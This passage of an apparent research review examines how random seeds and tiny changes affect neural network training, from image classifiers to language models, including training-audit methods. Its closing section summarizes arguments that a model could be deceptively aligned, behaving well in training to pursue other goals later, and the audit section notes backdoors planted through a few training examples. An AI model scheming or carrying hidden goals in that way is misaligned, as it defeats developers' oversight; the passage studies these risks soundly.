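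Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment with a slightly larger change, multiplying one weight by 1.001. In runs of 128 epochs, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. The two rates differed more in short runs, at 7.0% to 7.5% after the one-weight change and about 8.5% with different seeds, so a tiny change evidently needs a longer run to have its full effect.

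Summers and Dinneen found that changing the optimizer, learning rate or momentum, or adding gradient clipping, did not make their networks less variable. Kwok and colleagues and Altıntaş and colleagues found that some of the same settings had large effects on loss barriers. One likely reason is that barriers and churn measure different things, so two settings can produce very different barriers between copies while leaving the copies about equally likely to disagree on a borderline image.

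### Noise that starts late

Summers and Dinneen also tested whether the early part of training causes this variability. They trained networks identically for a number of epochs, then let one source of randomness vary until the end, using 100 networks for each point at which the randomness began. Networks that shared the first 50 of 500 epochs varied in accuracy nearly as much as networks with randomness from the start. If the early epochs were responsible, sharing them should have made the accuracies much more similar. The spread fell only gradually as the randomness was introduced later. Summers and Dinneen concluded that the start of training is not particularly sensitive.

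This probably does not contradict the earlier experiments, in which ResNet-20 became stable to training noise after about five epochs. Summers and Dinneen measured only the spread of accuracy in this experiment, not barriers, so the networks that separated at epoch 50 may well have finished in one basin. ResNet-14 is similar enough to ResNet-20 to make this likely, although the two experiments used different batch sizes and learning rates.

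Networks in the same basin can still disagree on individual images, because a barrier reflects how many mistakes the networks and their mixtures make, while churn depends on which mistakes they make. The linear models have a convex loss, which rules out barriers, yet pairs of them disagreed on 5.5% of images when all sources of randomness were switched on. Different initial weights alone produced only 0.5%, so most of the disagreement came from noise during training. That noise left each model at a slightly different point in the same basin, which moved borderline images from one class to another. Copies of a deeper network can disagree in the same way, since they can finish far apart within one basin.

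The late noise also continued for up to 450 epochs. Jordan instead made a one-time change to a single weight at different points in training, and found that earlier changes made the final predictions disagree more with those of the unchanged network. Predictions, like the basin where the network ends up, are therefore more sensitive to a single change early in training, but continuing noise can still alter predictions much later.

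This is a strong objection to the claim that the early phase determines everything. In small image classifiers, the first few epochs largely determine which basin a run reaches, but not how it will classify every borderline image. Repeating the late-noise experiment and measuring barriers and churn in the same networks would test this directly. Switching the noise off at different times would also show when each prediction becomes fixed.

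### Is the variation harmless?

Jordan argues that most of the variation in accuracy between runs comes from the limited size of the test set rather than from real differences in quality. He trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

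To test whether the best runs were really better, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Choosing a lucky seed would therefore have improved the published score without improving the classifier.

Single images showed the same pattern. One photograph was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two outcomes were unrelated, a run would get both right 21.97% of the time, and the observed figure was 21.83%. Each run behaves roughly as if it tossed a separate biased coin for every borderline image. If run after run gets image i wrong with probability εᵢ, and the outcomes for different images are independent, the variance of the test error is

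(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images. This gives a spread of 0.145 points, very close to the 0.149 that Jordan observed. To estimate how much the runs truly differ, he subtracted the coin-toss variance from the observed variance, with a small correction for the size of the test set. The remainder corresponds to a spread of only 0.033 points in true error, meaning the error on an unlimited supply of similar images.

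In the late-noise experiment, sharing the first 50 epochs could have settled some predictions without obviously changing the spread. According to the formula, when outcomes are independent, the spread grows with the square root of the variation on individual images, so a 19% drop in that variation would reduce the spread by only 10%. A drop of that size would be hard to see in Summers and Dinneen's data, where measurements of spread had a typical uncertainty of about 0.02 points.

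Jordan traces the coin tosses to a form of calibration. Among images that 30% to 40% of runs label as cats, about 30% to 40% are cats. If this holds exactly, two runs will disagree about as often as either is wrong, a result that Jordan credits to Jiang and colleagues (2021). The ResNet-14 networks fit this well: they were wrong on 10.0% of inputs and disagreed on 10.7%. The match was looser for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the networks were wrong on 28.1% and disagreed on 20.7%.

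The small spread in true error has important exceptions:

| Model and test data | Estimated spread in true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-V2 (new images meant to match ImageNet) | 0.071 |
| ResNet-18, ObjectNet (images unlike the training set) | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 0.257 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases | 0.21 |
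| BERT-large, same task | 2.08 |

The ResNet-18 figures all come from the same 1,000 networks, which performed almost equally well on ordinary photographs but varied more on sketches. Training pushes every run towards the same performance on data like the training set, but it has less effect on how each run handles unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning can also produce runs that truly differ in quality, as it did with BERT-large, and in that case training several times and keeping the best run can give a better model.

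Jordan's argument is convincing for average accuracy on familiar data, but it is less reassuring to somebody who depends on a single answer. If a classifier reads medical scans, a patient with a borderline scan may get a different result after retraining, even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. Average accuracy also gives little information about behaviour that nobody tested. For example, Chang and colleagues compared pairs of language models pretrained with different seeds and found that the same attack worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs.

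Rounding differences matter much less when they affect only the use of a finished model. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran one 1.7-billion-weight language model on two types of GPU. About 58% of the outputs in its main tests differed in at least one token, but accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point, and the nine main conclusions it rechecked all stayed the same. The weights were identical on both machines, so rounding could change only the wording of each answer, whereas rounding during training changes the weights used for all later answers.

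### Comparing methods and reporting seeds

A researcher who trains an old method and a new method once each cannot tell a small improvement from a lucky run. Sharing random numbers cancels much of the noise in many experiments, but giving both runs the same seed doesn't solve the problem here, because changing the method is enough to make the second run diverge from the first. ResNet-14 runs that shared everything except one bit disagreed almost as often as runs that shared nothing.

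In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek and built several new datasets to raise the scores. After weeks of comparing training recipes, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had measured between recipes, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

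They calculated how many runs a reliable comparison would need. Let σ be the spread between runs and Δ the difference in average score that the researcher wants to detect. For a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)²

runs. The table applies this formula to three of the experiments above.

| Experiment | Spread (points) | Difference to detect (points) | Runs per method |
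|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 2 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 12 |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 6 |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.2 | 36 |
| Fine-tuning for Greek | 4.4 | 6.3 | 11 |
| Fine-tuning for Greek | 4.4 | 3.2 | 40 |

No fixed number of seeds, such as three or five, is right for every study. Three runs can show that a result is very noisy, but they give only a rough estimate of how noisy it is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a spread of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The formula also assumes the researcher already knows the spread, so it is too optimistic when only a few runs are available.

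The number of runs needed also depends on the measure. Across the same three seeds, the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and the model always reasoned in Greek. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. A paper that reports the spread only for accuracy could therefore mislead readers about how reliable its other results are. In a long training run, almost any source of randomness produces nearly the full spread, so researchers can usually measure the spread by changing one overall seed.

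A larger test set can sometimes replace extra training runs. For a task with two classes, Jordan shows that the variance of the test error between runs is approximately the average error divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. With an average error of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.71 points on 1,000 test examples and 0.22 points on 10,000. This estimate requires no reruns, but it assumes that the runs are calibrated and equally good. It would have badly underestimated the spread for BERT-large.

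Researchers can also reduce the variation itself. Summers and Dinneen saved five versions of ResNet-14 during one run, each when a repeating learning-rate schedule reached zero, and averaged their predictions. This cut churn between runs from 10.7% to 6.1% without extra training. When they also averaged over shifted and mirrored copies of each test image, churn fell to 4.6%. Both methods need more computation for each prediction. Averaging 20 independently trained networks reduced churn to 2.0% but took 20 times as much training.

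### Checking a training claim by rerunning it

An auditor may want to rerun training to check a developer's claim about how it produced a model, and how closely the rerun must match the original depends on the claim. If the developer claims that a recipe usually reaches a certain accuracy, a few ordinary reruns are a fair test, even if they don't match the original bit for bit. If the developer claims that a particular set of weights came from a particular dataset, ordinary reruns are nearly useless. An honest rerun may finish almost as far from the original as a model trained with a different seed, so a mismatch isn't evidence of cheating. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) similarly treats determinism as a requirement to match to the purpose, based on which parts of the process need it and what it would take to achieve.

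Auditors can avoid much of the divergence by checking short stretches of training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, and the auditor starts from one saved version and tries to reach the next. Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, works this way and accepts small mismatches caused by rounding. But a dishonest developer could hide a change within the permitted mismatch. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 experiment, replacing one of 256 rows of text changed the batch's gradient by just over 2%. Open-1B's main batches contained the equivalent of 1,152 rows, so one replaced row would probably be harder to notice.

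If a training run can be repeated exactly, an auditor doesn't have to allow for small differences in the results. For Open-1B, Gensyn released the data, the training code, the weights at every hundredth step and a hash for every step. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the weights changes. To check a step, the auditor's computer does the work of the 48 GPUs used in training one after another, adds up the results in the original order and compares the resulting hash with the published one. The software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers, so an auditor doesn't need the original hardware.

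A full audit would still take about 880 days on a single H100, the data-centre GPU that Gensyn used. At the main batch size, 400 billion tokens make about 85,000 steps, and replaying each one would take around 15 minutes, judging by the speed of one eight-GPU machine. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps.

A partial audit is more likely to catch widespread changes than rare ones. If auditors replay a random 1% of the steps, they have a 1% chance of catching a single altered step and about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100. Early steps deserve extra attention if auditors are concerned with where the run ended up, because a tiny change there can alter the rest of the run. But a backdoor could enter at any point, so a search for one has to cover the whole run.

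Donaghy and colleagues go too far in stating that a complete audit would let an auditor be certain which biases a model may have. Knowing exactly what a model trained on does not reveal everything it learned. The audit also depends on Gensyn's proprietary library of mathematical operations, so an independent version of that library would make the audit more convincing.

Developers who can't accept a fivefold slowdown could instead train deterministically on one type of GPU and give auditors access to the same type, with the same software. This would also allow an exact comparison, with a slowdown closer to the modest overhead of deterministic training. But developers would have to preserve the complete set-up for as long as anyone might want to check the model, because a software update could change the last bit of a sum and make an accurately reported run fail the test.

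## How much of a run's long-run fate is settled early?

The "fate" of a training run can mean four things: whether the run produces a working model at all, how well that model scores on average, which basin it finishes in, and how it behaves on particular inputs. In small image classifiers, the first few epochs largely determine the basin. The other outcomes are settled at different times, some not until late in training.

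A spawning experiment repeated with many seeds could show how much of any measurable outcome is settled by the time the copies separate:

settled share = 1 − (average variance among copies of one network) / (variance across all runs)

The share of a run's final score that is settled by a given epoch is 1 if copies of the network from that epoch always finish with the same score, and 0 if they differ as much as unrelated runs do. For the accuracy of Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, the share was still close to 0 after 50 of 500 epochs.

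Most studies of language models compare only complete runs with different seeds. They measure how much an outcome varies, but not when the variation arises. Because the seed also determines the data order late in a run, an outcome can depend on the seed without being settled early.

### Whether a run converges

Some runs fail only because of an unlucky seed. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) trained eight language models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on one pass through OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The recipe was ordinary, with 272,687 steps, batches of 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and 2,000 steps of warm-up. The runs differed only in their initial weights and data order.

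Five runs converged and three did not. Oskin separated them by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The converged models had perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the failed ones had 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The failed models also did worse at predicting the last word of a passage, and the signals in their early layers varied in fewer independent ways.

All three failed models could still predict text, and the best of them had a loss only about 0.1 higher than the worst of the five good models, so failure here is a matter of degree. Eight runs are too few to estimate how often this recipe fails, since three failures in eight are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 9% to 76%.

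Noisy data can make a training run more likely to diverge. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, added random tokens to clean text and trained models with about 480 million to 5.2 billion weights. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps in a row. In one example, they trained a model with 1.3 billion weights four times on data that was 15% noise, changing only the seed, and two of the four runs diverged.

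Zhang and colleagues trained 20 seeds in each setting. On clean data, no run diverged at any model size, though 20 runs without a divergence are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. With noisy data, divergence became more common as they added more noise or more layers, while widening the layers had little effect. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of its tokens were noise. The data and architecture therefore affected how often runs diverged, and the seed determined which runs did.

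An early measurement can show that a training recipe risks divergence, but it cannot always show which seeds will diverge. Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest attention logit, the raw score used to compute how strongly one token attends to another, at step 1,000 of 20,000, when the earliest divergence occurred. When the learning rate was too high, every run that diverged had a logit above about 4,000, but so did some runs that stayed stable.

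Failures were rare in the largest public set of repeated language-model runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, a family of models built for research on training, to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each of the 50 runs took 143,000 steps. Only two were outliers, both at the largest size, with sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy.

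To see when those two runs went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues summarized each saved version with statistics of its weights, such as their overall size, and used a statistical model to sort the versions into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. Long before their scores fell, the two outliers had entered one state too soon and missed the usual next transition.

The states were useful for forecasting only in hindsight, even though the outcome seems to have been settled early. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably. Their saved models are public, so researchers could run a spawning experiment by restarting the two bad runs from points before the spikes, with the data in a new order. If nearly all the copies restarted from a given point failed, the failure was already settled by then. If most recovered,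 the early warning indicated only a higher risk.

### How different seeds diverge and reconverge

Average scores vary little between successful runs, in language models as in image classifiers, but similar averages can hide different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds at each PolyPythias size to track how alike the models' predictions were throughout training. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), it is

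KL = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

where the sum covers every possible next token. Identical predictions give zero. If one model splits its probability 90–10 between two tokens and the other splits it evenly, the divergence is 0.37.

Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, the models went through four phases:

| Phase | Steps | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | up to 16 | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
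| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | each token about as often as it occurs in the data |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | tokens that depend on the context, in ways that differ between seeds |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | increasingly similar tokens, in the larger models |

The models' loss fell almost continuously through all four phases, so during the third they were all improving while becoming less like each other. The fourth phase began at about the time the models developed induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

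Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest models never reconverged, and finished about as far apart as they had been before training. One of the five seeds, seed 3, was an outlier at 410 million weights, so the largest models might have looked even more alike without it.

The models also reconverged unevenly. They came to agree on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than untrained models, so the seed matters most where training examples are scarcest.

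The sharp divergence ended only 1.4% of the way through training. This doesn't establish a link with the brief early period in which small changes affect a network's basin, because these models had different initial weights and data orders from the start. The divergence shows when their differences became visible rather than when they arose. The learning rate was also still warming up for much of this time, which Fehlauer and colleagues warn may have affected the phases. The later reconvergence is more informative. Models with different seeds normally finish in separate basins, yet the larger ones made increasingly similar predictions, so models can come to behave alike even in separate basins.

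The early phases appear in different kinds of model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) studied more than 1,400 saved models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Some were transformers, and others used Mamba or RWKV, which process text without standard attention. In all of them, predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. Three simple measures (a word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to the context) explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words.

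Michaelov and colleagues also trained six seeds of each of the three designs on the same data. From step 80 onwards, the models' log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between designs. This is compatible with the sharp rise in KL divergence, because two models can rank words in the same order and have a correlation close to 1 while one puts much more probability on its top-ranked words than the other does.

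The phases also came in the same order when the training data was reordered. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of three measures. These were the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. They grouped the saved models into five states, much as van der Wal and colleagues had done, and found that sorting the data mainly changed how long a model spent in each state.

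In the smaller models, sorted data made training steadier and improved some scores, and reversing the verb-based order removed much of the improvement. These differences narrowed in larger models. Sorting also changed when the models saw source code, medical abstracts and other kinds of text, so the effects may come from subject matter rather than word difficulty. With only five broad states, two models could follow the same sequence of states while learning quite different things within each.

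Even a deliberate change to the earliest data can have less effect than the seed. Earlier research reported that a language model learns English from less text if it first trains on artificial sequences of matched brackets. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested this on six languages, with 500 steps of brackets followed by 10,000 steps of ordinary text, and ran each set-up with three seeds. For their smallest models, the brackets helped with all three seeds in 20 of 48 set-ups, hurt with all three in 6, and helped with some seeds but hurt with others in the remaining 22.

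If the brackets had no effect and each result were a coin toss, we would expect about 6 set-ups with three gains, so the method seems to help on average. But judging from a single run often gives the wrong answer about whether it helps in a particular set-up. These models trained on only about 655 million tokens, and longer training might shrink the benefit or make it more reliable.

### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

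Average performance is a poor summary when some runs acquire an ability and others do not. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether models that had learned addition could add longer numbers than those they had trained on. At many model sizes, most runs did either well or badly, so the average described neither group.

This affects how researchers interpret "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. If a researcher trains one model at each size, all with the same seed, the small models may fall into the weak group and the next one up into the strong group, so the ability seems to emerge at that size. With another seed, performance may rise smoothly. Both patterns occurred in the addition experiments.

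*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for the same effect within single training runs, using ten seeds at each PolyPythias size. Some abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned an attention pattern the task required, and the timing differed between runs.

This kind of randomness can also arise later in training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding the necessary pattern in every 1,000 steps. Over 143,000 steps, about 76% of runs would find it and 24% would not. The finished models would fall into two clear groups, even though the early steps hadn't determined which group each run would join. Alternatively, the initial weights might make the pattern much easier to find in some runs than in others. Comparing runs with different seeds can't separate these explanations. Copying a run shortly before the ability appears, and again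 much earlier, then continuing the copies with different randomness would show when the ability became likely.

### What training forgets about the initial weights

Training can also erase some features of the starting point. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the scale of the initial weights by multiplying the random weights of ResNet-9 by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and training the networks on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. The paper averaged test accuracy over ten seeds at each scale, then used the gap between the best and worst averages to measure how much the initial scale still affected accuracy after training.

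With plain SGD, batches of 128 and a low learning rate of 0.001, networks with the smallest initial weights reached 85.0% test accuracy and those with the largest reached 58.6%, although all of them fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap.

Under the same conditions, the gap was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon, another optimizer that reshapes the gradient before each step. A well-tuned SGD recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, had a gap of 0.0 and the best accuracy in the study, 94.2%. Whether the initial scale has a lasting effect therefore depends on the whole training recipe, not just the optimizer.

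Das and colleagues explain this with a network that has only two weights, u and v, and multiplies its input by both. If it has to return 1 for the input 1, the loss is (uv − 1)². Let r = 2(uv − 1). One step of gradient descent replaces u with u − ηrv and v with v − ηru. The imbalance between the weights, D = u² − v², then becomes

D · (1 − η²r²)

The terms proportional to η cancel, leaving only one proportional to η², so a step hardly changes the imbalance when the learning rate is low. Once the network fits the data, r is zero and the imbalance stops changing, which helps explain why thousands of extra epochs made so little difference.

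Other parts of a recipe erase the imbalance faster. Small batches keep individual gradients from vanishing. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies D by about 1 − 2ηλ at every step, even after the network has fitted the data. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel. Adding up these effects over a run gives three measures of how much forgetting has taken place:

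- for SGD noise, (1/B) · Σ η², where B is the batch size
- for weight decay, λ · Σ η
- for Adam and similar optimizers, Σ η

Each sum covers all the training steps. Das and colleagues call these sums "timescales", because forgetting depends on them rather than on the number of epochs. The values below ignore the gradual fall in the learning rate.

| SGD recipe | Timescale | Value | Accuracy gap (points) |
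|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.001, batch 128, 300 epochs | SGD noise | 0.0007 | about 26 |
| Rate 0.001, batch 128, 5,000 epochs | SGD noise | 0.012 | about 26 |
| Rate 0.01, batch 16 | SGD noise | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| Rate 0.01, batch 128, λ = 0.001 | weight decay | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| Rate 0.01, batch 128, λ = 0.005 | weight decay | 4.7 | below 1 |

The gap shrinks substantially once a timescale passes about 1. The formulas are exact only for very simple networks, so they are only a rough guide for ResNets. Batch normalization probably contributes too. It makes a layer's output independent of the overall scale of its weights, but the same learning rate then changes the direction of large weights more slowly. A 25-fold increase in scale slows this change in direction by a factor of about 625, so the networks with the largest initial weights were in effect training at a far lower learning rate.

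Even if training completely erases the initial imbalance between the weights, the starting point can still determine which basin the network ends up in. The two-weight network has solutions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the imbalance is zero at both. A run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) reaches the first, while one that starts at (−0.1, −0.1) reaches the second. The loss halfway between the solutions is 1, so a barrier separates them, even though both compute the same function.

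Experiments on real networks show the same separation. Das and colleagues found that Adam largely erased the effect of initialization scale in ResNet-9, but Kwok and colleagues found that it made ResNet-20 more sensitive to tiny weight changes. Das and colleagues averaged over seeds at each scale, which hides differences between individual runs. Their result covers only average performance on CIFAR-10, so it can't show that training erases every effect of the random initial weights.

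### Path dependence and AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, ask more broadly whether two similar training runs could produce models with different goals. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) use "path dependence" to mean how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. They are especially interested in generalization, or how a model acts in situations unlike those it trained on.

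Good performance in training doesn't determine which model a run produces, because several different models may perform equally well. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger gives the example of a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. It could learn to classify by colour or by shape, and the difference would appear only if someone swapped the colours. His main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. Such a model would act during training just like one that shared its developers' goals.

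Hubinger describes two possible worlds, and Hebbar and Hubinger work out what each would mean for developers:

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar runs | can produce very different models | produce nearly the same model |
| What determines the result | the order in which features develop | the data and a general bias, such as one towards simple solutions |
| Testing a half-trained model | a good guide to the final model | unreliable, as later training may replace what the test found |
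| Intervening early | can have lasting effects | the effects may disappear |
| Consistency between developers | requires closely matched procedures | comes more easily |

As evidence of high path dependence, Hubinger cites experiments in which copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, did equally well on examples similar to that data but very differently on dissimilar ones. He also cites reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, because identical set-ups often succeed in one run and fail in another.

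Hubinger cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the network eventually finds an exact algorithm whatever it did beforehand. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared the solutions found by gradient descent with those found by drawing random weights until a network fits the data. The two methods tended to find similar solutions, which suggests that the path training takes matters little. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both high and low path dependence plausible, along with many cases in between.

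The evidence from grokking is weaker than it looks, because networks may all arrive at the same algorithm after very different amounts of time. In the perturbation experiments, some copies had not learned the task when training stopped. Path dependence could therefore matter in a run of limited length even if it would disappear with unlimited training.

Hubinger considers deceptive alignment a serious risk whether path dependence is high or low, but for different reasons. Under high path dependence, he imagines a model that first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal and later learns how its training works. Training could correct the substitutes one by one, or teach the model to find out what its developers want and pursue that. But he thinks turning the rough goals into long-term ones would be a shorter path. A model with long-term goals would have a reason to do whatever training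 rewards, so its performance would improve at once. Training would then do little to correct those goals.

For the case of low path dependence, his argument is about simplicity. A deceptive model could have almost any long-term goal, while an aligned model has to represent the intended one, which may be complicated. There are therefore more ways to be deceptive, and the simplest deceptive model may be simpler than any aligned one. But a deceptive model has to work out what its training rewards before it acts, which takes extra computation, so a bias towards fast solutions would make deception less likely.

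Both arguments assume that a model has a separable goal and a good understanding of its own training, and experiments on basins don't establish either assumption. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), adds that arguments about the path may not be relevant, because the order of events won't matter if SGD favours one class of models over another and can always reach it.

### What the experiments can tell the two sides

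Changing one weight can send a network to another basin, but this butterfly effect does not by itself prove high path dependence, which in this sense concerns behaviour. Networks in separate basins can have nearly the same accuracy, so showing high path dependence also requires evidence of a link between basins and generalization.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023) calls two image classifiers mechanistically similar if the same changes to an image, such as a new background, leave both classifiers' predictions unchanged. It finds that if two networks lack linear mode connectivity, they rely on different mechanisms. This can hold only after accounting for relabelled neurons.

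Robert Kirk applied this idea to language models in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023). He reasoned that fine-tuning is approximately path-independent if it always produces linearly connected models. In earlier studies, copies of BERT often landed in separate basins and generalized differently, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, stayed connected. Kirk inferred that more pretraining makes fine-tuning less path-dependent. Kwok and colleagues later found that further pretraining made OLMo, and MultiBERT on some tasks, less stable in fine-tuning, which counts against Kirk's inference as a general rule.

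Evidence about behaviour is more useful. Hebbar and Hubinger separate two questions that a single scale of path dependence would combine. One is how well we can predict a model's final state from its state partway through training, and the other is how well we can predict the result of one run from another finished run. They leave open whether the two kinds of predictability go together.

PolyPythias gives a rough answer for small language models. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If four options are equally popular, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Finished models trained with different seeds had a κ of about 0.5. A model's agreement with its own final answers was also about 0.5 at step 10,000, 7% of the way through training,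 and rose for the rest of training.

The early model in a run therefore predicted that run's final answers about as well as a finished model trained with another seed did. If the early model had fixed the later answers, it would have agreed with the final model much more often, and if all runs led to the same model, finished models from different seeds would also have agreed much more often. Part of the change within a run was improvement, and the models were small and often wrong, so their answers may be weak evidence about the stable traits that concern alignment researchers.

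Some behaviour relevant to safety also varies between runs. In Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns, the models refused different requests after identical safety training. But different refusals don't necessarily mean different goals, and none of the models in these experiments were known to differ in their long-term goals. Most were also much smaller than the models in wide use, and most learned from a fixed set of data. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect what it learns from next, so an early chance difference could reinforce itself in a way that ordinary pretraining doesn't allow.

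Path dependence probably also varies between training procedures, as a commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued. It may vary between traits too. For example, a model's grammar might be nearly the same in every run while its response to an unusual request differs. Researchers could test this with a spawning experiment that compares how the copies act in unfamiliar situations. Measuring the settled share for each trait would then show when early accidents stop affecting it and which traits can still change.
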